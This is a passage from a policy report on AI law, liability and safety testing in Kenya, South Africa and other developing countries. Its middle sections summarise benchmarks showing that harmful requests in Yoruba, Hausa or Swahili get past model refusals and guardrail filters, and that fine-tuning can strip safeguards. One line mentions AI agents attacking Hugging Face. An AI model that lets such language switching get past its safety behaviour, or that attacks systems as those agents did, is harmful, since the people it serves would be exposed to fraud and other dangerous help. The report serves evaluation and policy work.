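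On 7 October, the Kenyan Senate's ICT committee recommended that the Senate drop the AI bill rather than amend it, according to iAfrica's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. Public submissions had called the bill premature without a national framework, an objection that *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* (Orembo, 2026) had raised in May. The committee also thought the penalties and compliance duties would drive local developers out of the market, according to *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026). The Senate listed the bill for a second reading on 26 November and had published no outcome by 1 December.

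The government is working on a policy instead. Its draft, published in July, would extend to foreign AI systems whose outputs people use in Kenya. That might cover Alibaba for a chatbot that runs in China, but not for an assistant on the hospital's own server, which a Kenyan company supplies and which produces its answers in Kenya. Unless the eventual law also covers the developer of the model inside a product, the clause won't reach most adapted models.

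Kenya's ICT ministry planned to send the policy to Cabinet in December 2026 and start drafting a new bill in January 2027, according to Kahawatungu's *Kenya Plans AI Law in 2027 as MPs Raise Concerns Over Misinformation*. In November the High Court set 13 May 2027 as the deadline for the state to have its AI rules in place, iAfrica reports. That leaves only about four months for drafting, in an election year.

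### South Africa starts again

South Africa's government gazetted a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026. Two weeks later, the news outlet News24 reported that several academic journals cited in it did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April and said that the fictitious sources had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the document, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The formal notice of withdrawal followed on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

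Malatsi blamed the drafters' undeclared use of AI. He told Daily Maverick (*Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, 2026) that his office had checked the substance but had not thought to check the bibliography.

The withdrawal did not repeal any protection, because a draft policy gives nobody rights, but it delayed the policy. According to iAfrica's *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, a new draft should reach Cabinet by March 2027, and Cabinet's approval would then only open another round of public comment. An AI statute would come later still.

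South Africa's Parliament has begun to discuss an AI law. In November a committee researcher, Khanyisani Xulu, proposed an AI Act that would regulate systems by risk and require independent audits of the most important ones. iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* reports that the Act would bring the existing regulators for data, competition, consumers and communications into a joint forum rather than create a new regulator. MPs doubted whether anyone can realistically audit a complex AI system. The committee has not adopted the proposal.

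### The position in six countries

Nigeria, Egypt, Rwanda and Uganda also rely on data protection laws, and their AI strategies or policies are at different stages. In early 2026 Nigerian lawmakers were considering a digital economy bill that would set duties for high-risk AI.

| Country | Data law in force | When it reaches a foreign company | Main texts on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Data Protection Act, 2019 | It processes data of people in Kenya | Strategy for 2025–2030; draft policy; bill facing rejection |
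| Nigeria | Data Protection Act, 2023 | It processes data of people in Nigeria | National strategy |
| South Africa | Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013 | It uses equipment or other means in South Africa | Draft policy, withdrawn |
| Egypt | Law 151 of 2020 | The act is also an offence where it took place | Second national strategy, 2025 |
| Rwanda | Law 058 of 2021 | It processes data of people in Rwanda | National policy, 2023 |
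| Uganda | Data Protection and Privacy Act, 2019 | It handles data about Ugandan citizens | Strategy in preparation in 2025 |

The strategies and policies in the last column do not bind companies. A strategy can also mislead readers about how much a government controls. Abubakari Saddiq Adams, a consultant, argues in CircleID's *Africa Is Adopting AI but Who Is Governing the Risks?* that institutions still have to decide who approves a system, who monitors it and who is responsible when it fails.

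### What the older laws already cover

Data protection law applies most strongly to the Nairobi company because the company trained its model on past patient conversations. These are health data, which Kenya's Data Protection Act treats as sensitive. The hospital needs a lawful ground to share them, and the company must keep them secure. A fine-tuned model can also repeat parts of its training text, so uploading the adapted model to Hugging Face might publish a patient's words abroad.

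The same Act gives people rights over significant decisions that a machine makes alone. This matters for a Kenyan lender that uses an adapted model to refuse loans, but an assistant that answers medical questions does not usually make decisions in the legal sense.

The ministry says that foreign companies handling Kenyans' personal information must obey the Act. On that reading, the Act covers Huawei or Alibaba when a Kenyan clinic rents a model on their cloud, but it doesn't cover Alibaba when the clinic downloads the weights, because the company then receives no patient data. A lawyer could argue that Alibaba processed Kenyans' data when it trained Qwen on text from the internet, but this would be hard to prove because Alibaba keeps its training data private.

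Kenya has also enforced this law. In six years its data commissioner handled over 13,000 complaints, issued 459 determinations and took 206 enforcement actions, according to Kenyan Digest's *High Court Questions ODPC Power to Award Compensation, Sets Aside KSh1.25m Award*. She ordered one lender, Platinum Credit, to pay a man 900,000 shillings (about $7,000) in compensation. None of the cases listed in the article concerned AI. The High Court set aside an award of 1.25 million shillings against a Nairobi healthcare business because the judge doubted that the Act lets the commissioner award compensation at all. Earlier awards stand, and she can still impose fines and order corrections. If other judges agree with him, a patient whose data the Nairobi company misused would have to go to court for damages.

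A wrong dose falls under consumer and health law. South Africa's Consumer Protection Act of 2008 is unusually useful because it defines goods to include software. A producer, importer, distributor or retailer can be liable for harm from unsafe goods even if it was not careless, although a distributor or retailer can avoid liability if it could not reasonably have been expected to find the defect. If the hospital were in Johannesburg, a patient could therefore sue the local company that sold the assistant without proving negligence. In Kenya, a patient would more likely rely on the hospital's ordinary duty of care or complain to the council that licenses hospitals and doctors.

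Under South African law, software can also be a medical device. How a company describes its product affects whether rules of this kind apply. An assistant that explains a leaflet might fall outside them, while one that recommends a dose for a particular child is much less likely to.

Cybercrime law punishes the person who misuses a model. In Kenya, a fraudster who writes fake bank letters with a version of Llama stripped of its safeguards commits the same offence as one who writes them by hand. A 2025 amendment to Kenya's law allowed a state committee to block, without going to court, websites and applications suspected of hosting material such as terrorist content or child abuse images. In July 2026 the High Court struck down that power because it lacked judicial oversight, according to HapaKenya's *High Court declares 2 sections of the Cybercrimes Amendment Act as unconstitutional* (2026).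 Officials would now need a judge's approval to make internet providers block a page offering a model that produces child abuse images.

The court also struck out an offence of communicating in a way "likely" to cause someone's suicide, which it found too vague. A case against the makers of a harmful chatbot on that ground will need a more precise law.

Banks answer to their own regulators. Kenya's central bank has drafted guidelines that ask banks using advanced AI to consider bias and whether they can explain the results. South Africa's Financial Sector Conduct Authority has decided to wait for work by the international Financial Stability Board, according to iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. Rules like these reach the fine-tuner indirectly, because a bank that has to explain a refused loan will demand the explanation from whoever supplied the model.

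Public procurement works the same way and needs no new statute. A county government can make a contract conditional on the supplier naming the base model, providing test results and promising to pay for harm. This is one of the few tools that also works on a foreign company, if it wants the contract.

### Vietnam, Kazakhstan, India and Brazil

Some developing countries have gone further than any of the six. Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025, and Vietnam's National Assembly passed one in December. India chose voluntary guidelines. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house.

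| | Vietnam | Kazakhstan | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Law since March 2026 | Law since January 2026 | Guidelines, November 2025 | Senate bill |
| Fine-tuners | Named, as a kind of developer | Not named; duties fall on owners, holders and users | Not a separate category | Not named; duties fall on developers, distributors and those who apply AI |
| Open models | No full exemption | No full exemption | No duties to be exempt from | No full exemption |
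| Foreign developers | Covered if active in Vietnam; some need a local contact or representative | Covered for activity in Kazakhstan | Not bound | Covered for systems supplied in Brazil |
| Enforcer | Ministry of Science and Technology | Ministry of AI and Digital Development | Existing regulators, under their own laws | Data protection authority, with sector regulators |

Vietnam's law deals most directly with our Nairobi firm's situation. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, trains, tests or fine-tunes all or part of a model and directly controls the technical method, the training data or the model's parameters. The definition has no computing threshold like the European Commission's. A five-person company in Hanoi that trained an adapter on 100 examples could therefore be a developer, and it would also be the provider if it sold the assistant under its own name.

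Under the Vietnamese law, if a high-risk system causes harm even though everyone has run it properly, the deployer must also compensate the victim first. It can then seek the money from the provider or developer if their agreement allows it. A patient in Hanoi could find and sue the hospital, but the hospital could recover money only under its contract, which would be with the local company and not with Alibaba.

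Vietnam requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a legal point of contact in the country, and some need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. This ensures there is someone to contact, but only at companies that supply systems in Vietnam. Publishing weights on an American website probably does not count as supplying them there.

Kazakhstan's law leaves more to interpretation. If a clinic in Almaty buys an adapted model, the law's categories of owners and holders fit the clinic and its supplier reasonably well, but they don't distinguish the team that retrained the model from the company that built it. Someone who removed the model's refusals could have duties similar to those of someone who only switched the system on.

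India's guidelines recommend relying on existing laws for now, including the data protection and information technology acts, and clarifying how those laws apply to developers, deployers and users. This spares small teams the cost of compliance, but voluntary guidelines do little for patients. Patients in Nairobi have no stronger protection.

Brazil has the clearest enforcement decision against an AI developer, made under its data protection law while its AI bill was still in the Senate. In July 2024 the national data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train its AI or face a daily fine of 50,000 reais. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users more clearly and make it easier to object. Meta publishes the Llama models, so a regulator in a developing country did influence what goes into an open developer's training data, though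 it acted before training, when Meta still needed the data.

### Reaching a company with no local office

African regulators and courts have shown that they can reach large foreign companies. In July 2025 Uganda's data protection office found that Google had broken the law by not registering with it and gave the company 30 days to register. Google had argued that it had no presence in Uganda. In Nigeria, the consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 over WhatsApp's privacy terms, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that Meta could face claims in Kenya from people who had moderated its content in Nairobi, although Meta had objected that it was not registered or resident there.

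These companies had users, advertisers or contractors in the country, so they had something to lose by ignoring an order. A developer that only publishes weights may have no customers there. Moonshot earns nothing when a Kenyan team downloads Kimi and runs it privately, and Kenya has no account to freeze or service to suspend. Alibaba and Huawei are more exposed because they sell cloud services in Africa. A government could make responsible handling of open models a condition of that business, but enforcing the condition could cut off a service its own companies depend on.

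A private claimant has a harder task. If the mother whose child got the wrong dose wanted to sue Alibaba in Nairobi, she would first need the court's permission to serve papers abroad. She would also have to show a link between the harm and Kenya, which is the easy part. If she won and Alibaba had no assets in Kenya, she would have to ask a Chinese court to recognise the judgment. Chinese courts do so only under a treaty or where they accept that the other country would treat Chinese judgments the same way. Any sensible lawyer would turn down that case, since she could sue the local hospital instead.

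Ngugi thinks Kenya should concentrate on how companies deploy AI tools in the country, because no Kenyan regulator can compel a foreign firm to open its code for an audit. This approach is realistic, but it leaves local companies with the legal risk for faults they did not create, which is a large part of the case against heavy penalties.

### Proving which model caused the harm

Even in a claim against the hospital, the mother has to show what the assistant told her, and she may have only her memory of it. Asking again proves little, because a language model can answer the same question differently a minute later. The hospital would need to have kept the conversation and a record of the model's version and settings at the time.

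Keeping records costs little, but it conflicts with data protection because the conversations are health data, which the hospital shouldn't hold longer than necessary. A regulator could resolve this by setting a period, such as a year, during which hospitals must store the conversations securely.

Blame can move up the chain only if somebody compares the assistant with the base model. The hospital's supplier could do that if it kept both files, but it would have less reason to look hard if the fault might be its own. The Parliament of Kenya digest describes duties to keep datasets and system documentation, which would have given an outside expert records to examine. Those duties would have lapsed with the rest of the bill.

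Brazil's consumer code also lets a judge shift the burden of proof, requiring the supplier to disprove a plausible claim when the consumer is in a weaker position. A similar rule would help the mother in Nairobi more than most AI-specific duties and give the company a strong reason to keep its test results.

### Who would enforce it?

Kenya's ministry told MPs in late November that the 2026/27 budget contains no money specifically for developing or regulating AI. The bill would still have given the Commissioner the power to inspect premises, audit systems, investigate complaints and run supervised trials. It would also have required anyone appointed to have a master's degree and long experience. People with those qualifications are scarce, and private companies pay them more.

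The existing data commissioner has issued 459 determinations, equal to about 3.5% of the complaints she handled. She may have settled or dismissed many of the others in different ways, so this is not a failure rate. The complaints were mostly disputes about misused phone numbers, photographs and loan records. An official can understand these by reading a file, but checking whether a retrained model still refuses harmful requests takes a graphics card, test questions in Swahili and someone who knows how to use both.

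Critics of the bill also complained about the number of regulators. HapaKenya's *Kenya's proposed AI Bill is a threat to innovation and freedom* (2026) lists three new bodies besides the data commissioner and the communications authority. The complaint is somewhat overstated, since Parliament's digest lists only the Commissioner's office and an advisory committee, and the bill would have let the Commissioner delegate powers to existing regulators. But the general worry is fair, because banks, media and courts in Kenya are each getting their own AI rules, and two lawyers at the firm Bowmans, quoted by iAfrica, have raised concerns about harmonisation. The South African idea of a forum of existing regulators would be cheaper, if one of them has the technical staff.

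### Do early rules protect patients or burden local teams?

The argument against binding rules now is mostly that smaller developers would struggle to comply with them. HapaKenya reports that critics think heavy fines push out local innovators and favour multinationals with large legal budgets. Nyongesa (2026), in *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, worries that a university student with a small project could fall under rules meant for billion-dollar companies. In South Africa, Malatsi similarly warns against using regulation to "stifle opportunity".

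If the law set the same penalties for the Nairobi company and Alibaba, only the Nairobi company would be punished in practice. A fine of five million shillings could close it, and its directors could go to prison. The same fine would be negligible for Alibaba, and Kenya probably could not collect it.

Some of the critics' other claims are weaker. HapaKenya warns that the bill would force start-ups onto local infrastructure that does not yet exist at the necessary scale, but according to the digest, the bill left localisation to later regulations. A localisation rule would also do much less harm to teams that use open weights, which can already run the model on a machine in the hospital, than to companies that rent closed American models.

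An essay from Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that European AI rules carry individualist values that may not suit African societies, and that African states may adopt them anyway to keep access to European markets. The concern about values has little bearing on a model that recommends a wrong dose, since communities that put the common good first presumably also want correct medical advice. The objection matters more for who gets a say in the rules and for companies left with paperwork designed for another market.

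One argument for early rules is that people already use these products. Monyango, in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*, wants institutions, not algorithms, to answer for decisions about jobs, loans and insurance. Even Ngugi, who criticised the bill's penalties, said the legal gap was real. In February 2026, activists asked the High Court in Kerugoya to halt high-risk AI in the public sector until safeguards existed. The judge certified the matter as urgent but declined to order a halt before hearing the government, according to Nairobi Leo's *Court Issues Fresh Orders Affecting AI Use in Kenya*.

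Chen and Sukhatme argue in *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* that countries which set out predictable frameworks early attract more investment and bargain better with the United States and China. Their main example is Mauritius, which published a strategy in 2018 and led sub-Saharan Africa in a 2024 index of AI readiness. This is thin evidence for binding law, because a strategy is not a law and Mauritius was already well run and relatively rich when it wrote one. Their advice to put data protection and AI risk into agreements with China is more useful, because a government negotiating over data centres or training places has leverage that it will not have with a developer that has already published its weights.

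Considering the duties separately resolves much of the disagreement. The Nairobi company can, at little cost, test its assistant before launch, restore lost refusals with a few dozen examples, name the base model and record its own changes. It cannot document Alibaba's training data. The workforce impact assessment that the Kenyan bill required of providers whose systems affect jobs would be a poor use of the company's five-person team's time. A law limited to the first four duties would burden local teams far less than the bill, and the patient would lose almost no protection.

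Grace periods can help too. When Vietnam's law took effect, systems already in use had a year to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance. Kenya could do the same and replace prison for a missed assessment with an order to carry one out. The local company would still be accountable for the base model's faults, unless the government demands test results the next time it buys something from Alibaba.

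## Who tests adapted models in local languages and services?

If Kenya required the Nairobi company to test its assistant before launch, somebody would have to write the test. Developers and researchers run most safety tests in English. Liz Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa and helps draft Kenya's AI policy, argues that they also test for the wrong dangers. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026), she writes that a model can pass every safety test for the most advanced systems and still cause harm where people use it.

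### Model risk and deployment risk

Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people, attack computers or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when an organisation uses a system, even if the same model worked safely in another country. Orembo's examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes informal workers, a welfare system that allows no appeal, and a medical translator that fails in a language nobody tested. She adds that safety rules usually assume working courts, regulators and newspapers, and that without them a published test report may change nothing.

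She describes a model that stays the same while its surroundings change. The Nairobi company has also changed the model, so its hospital has even less reason to rely on tests of the original Qwen.

The case for common international tests is strongest for misuse, because someone can attack a Kenyan bank with an open model from any country and give the instructions in English. British and American testers' measurements of Kimi K3's hacking ability were as useful in Nairobi as in London, and 54 African countries would gain little by each repeating the work. In *When artificial intelligence models begin to 'steal', Africa must pause and think*, Ageyo, editor-in-chief of Kenya's Nation Media Group, draws a related lesson from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Ageyo thinks the first line of defence is inside the laboratories, because a model's makers have already settled much of what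 it will do by the time it is public.

Orembo accepts that these dangers are real, so the disagreement is mostly about which to test first. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Kenya's special envoy on technology took a similar view at a roundtable that February. He said some scientists should study rogue AI, but the existential threats Africa faced were to democracy, social harmony and human agency.

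Misuse and deployment risks also overlap. If a model refuses a fraudster's request in English, he can try again in Yoruba. If the model complies, testers who used only English have missed both kinds of risk.

### Refusals outside English

Switching language often gets harmful requests past a model's refusals. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, pairs each harmful request in English with a version in one of those languages, worded as a native speaker might put it. Refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in the four languages tested.

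A model that refuses less often does not necessarily give more dangerous help, because it may not understand the question well enough to answer it. Two studies from October 2026 show how badly poor comprehension can distort refusal rates. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found that two Llama models and Aya 101, which was trained partly on Yoruba, refused many harmful prompts in English and none in Yoruba. GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model, refused 46 percentage points less often in Yoruba than in English. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, a model that the researchers had not yet tuned seemed to refuse all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, but another AI model, acting as judge, rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality. The tested model often failed to engage with the Hausa at all, and it was also unhelpful on 74.4% of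 harmless prompts.

Poor model comprehension probably explains much of the refusal rates in both Hausa and Yoruba, which on their own would make Hausa speakers seem perfectly safe and Yoruba speakers completely exposed. The difference between the two rates may depend partly on whether a researcher counts a muddled answer as a refusal.

*TukaBench* (2026), which tests whether prompts can get models past their safeguards, counts off-topic answers separately from harmful ones. Languages with less training text did worse when the two were combined. Swahili had the strongest explicit refusals. Models often refused nearly half of the harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and the African languages, but they went off topic more often in the African languages. A mother asking a hospital's AI assistant about a safe dose could be refused or get an off-topic answer.

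Swahili is also one of the African languages that models handle best. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared several models on seven tasks in 14 African languages. On average, every model did better in English than in the African languages, but Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. A company that gets a good result in Swahili may therefore learn little about how the same assistant performs in Luganda or Wolof.

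Language also affects the filters that a host can put around a model. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested models in ten African languages and found that strong models, open and closed, kept much of their safety performance. Guardrail models, which screen another model's inputs and outputs, became much less accurate. Nearly all the models did better when given the same prompts in English. A host could translate each question before filtering it, but a mistranslation might let a dangerous request through.

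*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these tests to include Swahili, a joint exercise by government AI institutes. Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and attempts to bypass safeguards, and the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all. Human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in every language were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English scores.

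In Swahili, however, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category of harm. Reviewers saw answers that switched to English, repeated the question, or gave part of the instructions after a mild disclaimer. The AI judge also made mistakes, such as missing a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

A 31-point gap would matter a great deal to anyone choosing a base model, but the institutes anonymised the results, so a Ugandan team building on Gemma cannot find out whether Gemma was the better or worse of the two.

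### Medical answers in Hausa

*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) is closer to the hospital's problem than refusal tests, which don't reveal wrong doses. It compares medical answers in English and Hausa from five models that a clinic could run locally and from one frontier model. Initially, 5% of the local models' English answers and 38% of their Hausa answers were rated harmful. Adjudication lowered the Hausa figure to 25%. The frontier model gave no harmful answers in either language, so neither the questions nor Hausa itself can explain the failures.

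The local models did best on sickle cell disease in English and worst on it in Hausa. Sickle cell is common in northern Nigeria, where most Hausa speakers live. A clinic that tested the assistant only in English would have picked sickle cell as its safest subject.

Medical fine-tuning did not help in Hausa either. One small medical model, a version of Google's MedGemma, returned nothing for most Hausa prompts. The study covers only one African language and a few conditions, and models might well do better in Swahili. Still, it suggests that clinics may get worse advice if they protect patients' privacy by keeping data on their own servers.

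Other researchers have built broader medical tests. *CLINIC* (2025) covers 15 languages, including Hausa, Somali and Swahili, and checks for invented facts and disparaging answers. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested 56 models on six medical datasets, five times each, in languages that include Swahili, Wolof and Yoruba. Much of that test is multiple choice, which is easy to score but unlike real use, where a parent describes a sick child in her own words.

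### Do African models come with a safety test?

Published African models seem to come with capability scores but seldom with safety scores. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for evaluations of AI in African settings between November 2022 and December 2025 and found 12 with enough documentation to study. Only three tested safety across languages. Two were international exercises in which Kenya took part, and the third tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The African-built systems on the list, such as Lelapa AI's small language model and a speech recogniser from Sunbird AI in Uganda, appear under capability benchmarks.

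The list is not exhaustive, and some companies probably test in private. The clearest exceptions are research models built for safety, such as the fine-tuned versions that *AfriGuard* compares with their base models. Probably no hospital or other customer has yet asked a local supplier for a refusal score in Swahili.

### What a test needs

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows that a rough test in several languages can be run in about two hours on one consumer computer. The researchers used software to translate 100 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, into Swahili, Yoruba, Hindi, Bengali and Tagalog. They gave all the versions to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and a small guardrail model labelled the answers as safe or unsafe.

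The results exclude 25 copyright prompts because the Llama model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so it looked safer in Yoruba only because it was less able. The labelling is also weak, given what *AfriGuard* found about guardrail models. A good result from such a test would prove little until a native speaker had read the answers, though a bad one would still be worth knowing.

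Paying people to read the answers probably costs more than the computing. Someone who spends two minutes on each of 440 answers needs about 15 hours, and medical answers have to be read by a nurse or a doctor. Vij and colleagues also advise testers to adapt prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. They recommend having several people check the answers, because their own reviewers sometimes changed their minds on a second reading.

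Larger tests need graphics cards, which few African researchers have. An essay from Brookings, an American think tank, cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African competition platform, in which only 1% had a graphics card on site and 4% paid for one in the cloud. The rest used ordinary laptops or free online tools. One Nvidia A100 card cost the equivalent of 75% of Kenya's annual GDP per person. Hardware is not always the obstacle. Adan and colleagues describe a Spanish-led study of software for reading pregnancy scans that ran on a single consumer-grade card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, but no African institution designed the study or did the analysis.

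Open weights help testers most by giving them access. Outsiders can test a closed model only on its maker's terms, and the Brookings essay quotes an African safety researcher who met scepticism when he asked for access. Anyone can download Qwen, test it without Alibaba's permission, examine its internal workings and repeat the test years later on the same file. The essay's objection that researchers who rely on open models still depend on what developers choose to share applies to future models, but not to those a university has already downloaded.

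That freedom applies only to the base model. The Nairobi company's version exists only on its own machines and the hospital's server, so an outside tester needs permission from the company or the hospital. A Kenyan university can test Alibaba's model more easily than the Kenyan assistant built on it, unless a law or a purchasing contract requires the company to hand over a copy.

### Who could run the tests

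The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, known until late 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only developing country.

Kenya's role has grown. In the language exercise, Kenyan staff reviewed the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis. In a July 2025 exercise on AI agents, they wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise, and the scoring tools came from the institutes in charge. The automated judges in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and the people best placed to notice their errors had no control over the tools.

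Adan and colleagues call this a control gap, which more resources on the same terms would not close. They admit the documents can't show whether Kenya chose its role, and Canada, a rich country, has no record of running models either. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no computing of its own. That lack should be fixable for the small open models that local companies adapt, since the rough test above ran on one desktop-class machine. Kenya's Communications Authority could also ask for such a test in its regulatory sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI products.

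Two universities in Johannesburg built a test of how models classify sentiment in African languages. They had no outside funding, worked largely on their own hardware and relied on volunteers to label the text. The University of Cape Town announced the African Compute Initiative in February 2026 to share graphics cards with researchers at other African universities.

Groups that work mainly on policy, such as Research ICT Africa, can collect evidence of what goes wrong. At the February roundtable, Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the United Nations, said that databases of AI incidents contain so little from Africa that searching for "Africa" brings up African American cases. Orembo thinks civil society groups often see harm from deployed systems long before anyone formally reports it. Their records could supply test questions that a laboratory abroad might not think to ask.

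### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

At the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres argued that safety travels with the technology when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. Orembo thinks this assumes that countries already agree on what safety is. She says the safety session dealt with making national frameworks compatible and did not address that question.

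Most governments from developing countries talked about power and capacity instead. A delegate from Pakistan said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and a South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that evidence about the risks of AI will be concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure. The joint tests support this, because the institutes that led each one also ran the models and built the analysis tools.

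The UN's independent scientific panel on AI presented a preliminary report at the same meeting. It found that AI systems are least predictable in places with few resources, and gave the example of machines translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Tests for the ability to build weapons would not catch that mistake.

*Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in September South Africa's president asked the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, to set up an international mechanism for evaluating AI. China's membership might make it easier to get information from Alibaba or Moonshot, but it would also give China a say in tests of its own companies' models. The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai would face the same conflict of interest if it took up testing.

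### Certificates, a regional centre or a duty on deployers

African governments could accept test certificates from abroad, share a testing centre, or make each deployer test before use. Each option would catch different faults in the Nairobi assistant.

| Fault | Foreign certificate for the base model | Regional centre | Hospital and its supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model can help someone attack a bank | Should reveal it | Would need scarce specialists | Too hard for them to test |
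| Fine-tuning has weakened the refusals | Would miss it | Could find it if it had the file | Can find it in an afternoon |
| The assistant gives wrong doses in Swahili | Would miss it | Could write questions and check samples | Can find it if a nurse reads the answers |
| Patients cannot reach a person when it fails | Would miss it | Would probably miss it | Can see it at once |

Accepting foreign test results costs almost nothing and makes sense for hacking and weapons risks. Buyers still need to check what a certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that AI suppliers may cite, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so a company could meet it and still sell an assistant that nobody had tested in Swahili.

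Orembo favours a regional institute under the African Union because few of Africa's 54 countries could build one alone. Ageyo also wants regional centres, which would test advanced models before they are used in sensitive sectors. A first attempt is under way in Eswatini, where the standards authority and a company, AICE Africa, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre on 27 October 2026. According to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*, one aim is to depend less on assessments from outside Africa. The testing laboratory is still only a proposal. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* reports that the centre will begin with the authority's own operations, and that certification must wait for validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

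Funding would be a problem for any such centre. All 12 projects that Adan and colleagues studied ran on temporary grants, credits or partnerships, but a testing centre needs lasting funding because developers keep releasing new models. Since it could not examine every assistant in every clinic, it would do more good by publishing question sets in the main regional languages, training native speakers to score answers, and testing the few dozen base models that local companies use most. Unlike the institutes in the joint exercise, it should name the models it tests.

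In *Who will decide whether AI is safe for Africa?* (Business & Financial Times, 2026), published in Ghana on 1 December, Paulette Watson argues that African governments and businesses should develop the institutions, technical means and people to independently evaluate the technologies their economies rely on. Including businesses is sensible, because a Ghanaian bank knows its customers' questions better than a laboratory does. But independence is harder for a business, since a bank that tests its own AI assistant has a reason to pass it.

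Requiring deployers to test is still the only option that covers every adapted model. Panellists at the February roundtable suggested making safety benchmarks and audits part of public purchasing. The hospital would run the shared questions on the finished assistant, have a nurse read the answers, and give the results to the ministry, which could repeat a sample of the tests. A small clinic could ask its supplier to do the testing, as long as someone from the clinic read the medical answers.

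The amount of testing should also depend on what the assistant is allowed to do. iAfrica's *Africa’s AI Push Needs Authority Limits for Autonomous Agents*, an opinion article by a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, argues that a weaker model with broad permissions can be riskier than a stronger one in a sealed environment. It recommends light controls for an assistant that only reads and summarises, and strict ones for an agent that can approve a loan or change a benefit record. By this standard, the Nairobi assistant would need much more testing once the hospital let it book appointments or alter prescriptions, even if nobody had changed its weights.

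## Who would answer if an adapted farming assistant gave harmful advice?

Even a well-tested assistant will sometimes be wrong, and then somebody has to explain the mistake and perhaps pay for the damage. Sunflower, the Ugandan system built on Alibaba's Qwen, is a good example because its makers have published more about it than most small teams do about theirs. A farmer might lose a crop after Sunflower gives wrong advice about a pesticide, or a stranger might download Sunflower, remove its safeguards and use it for fraud. Nobody has reported either case.

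### What Sunbird built

Sunbird AI is a non-profit research organisation in Kampala. Its technical report, *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025), describes two models adapted from Qwen 3, with 14 billion and 32 billion weights. Much of the text the researchers needed was not on the internet, so they scanned out-of-print books, transcribed over 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station, Simba FM, and added dictionaries, proverbs and Bible translations in 28 languages. After removing duplicates, they had about 750 million characters. The Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, and Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for the work.

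Sunbird did far more fine-tuning than our Nairobi firm. Even so, the main stage of training for its larger model took only about eight hours on eight Nvidia H200 cards, less than a hundredth of the computing that would normally make Sunbird a provider under the European guidelines.

The published tests mostly measure translation. The team generated 100 English sentences covering 20 everyday situations, and professionals translated them into 31 Ugandan languages. The chrF score measures how many short runs of letters a machine's translation shares with the human one. In translation into English, the larger Sunflower averaged 0.435, compared with 0.408 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.354 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Five of the sentences cover farming advice, but they test whether the model can translate the advice, and nobody checked whether the advice was right.

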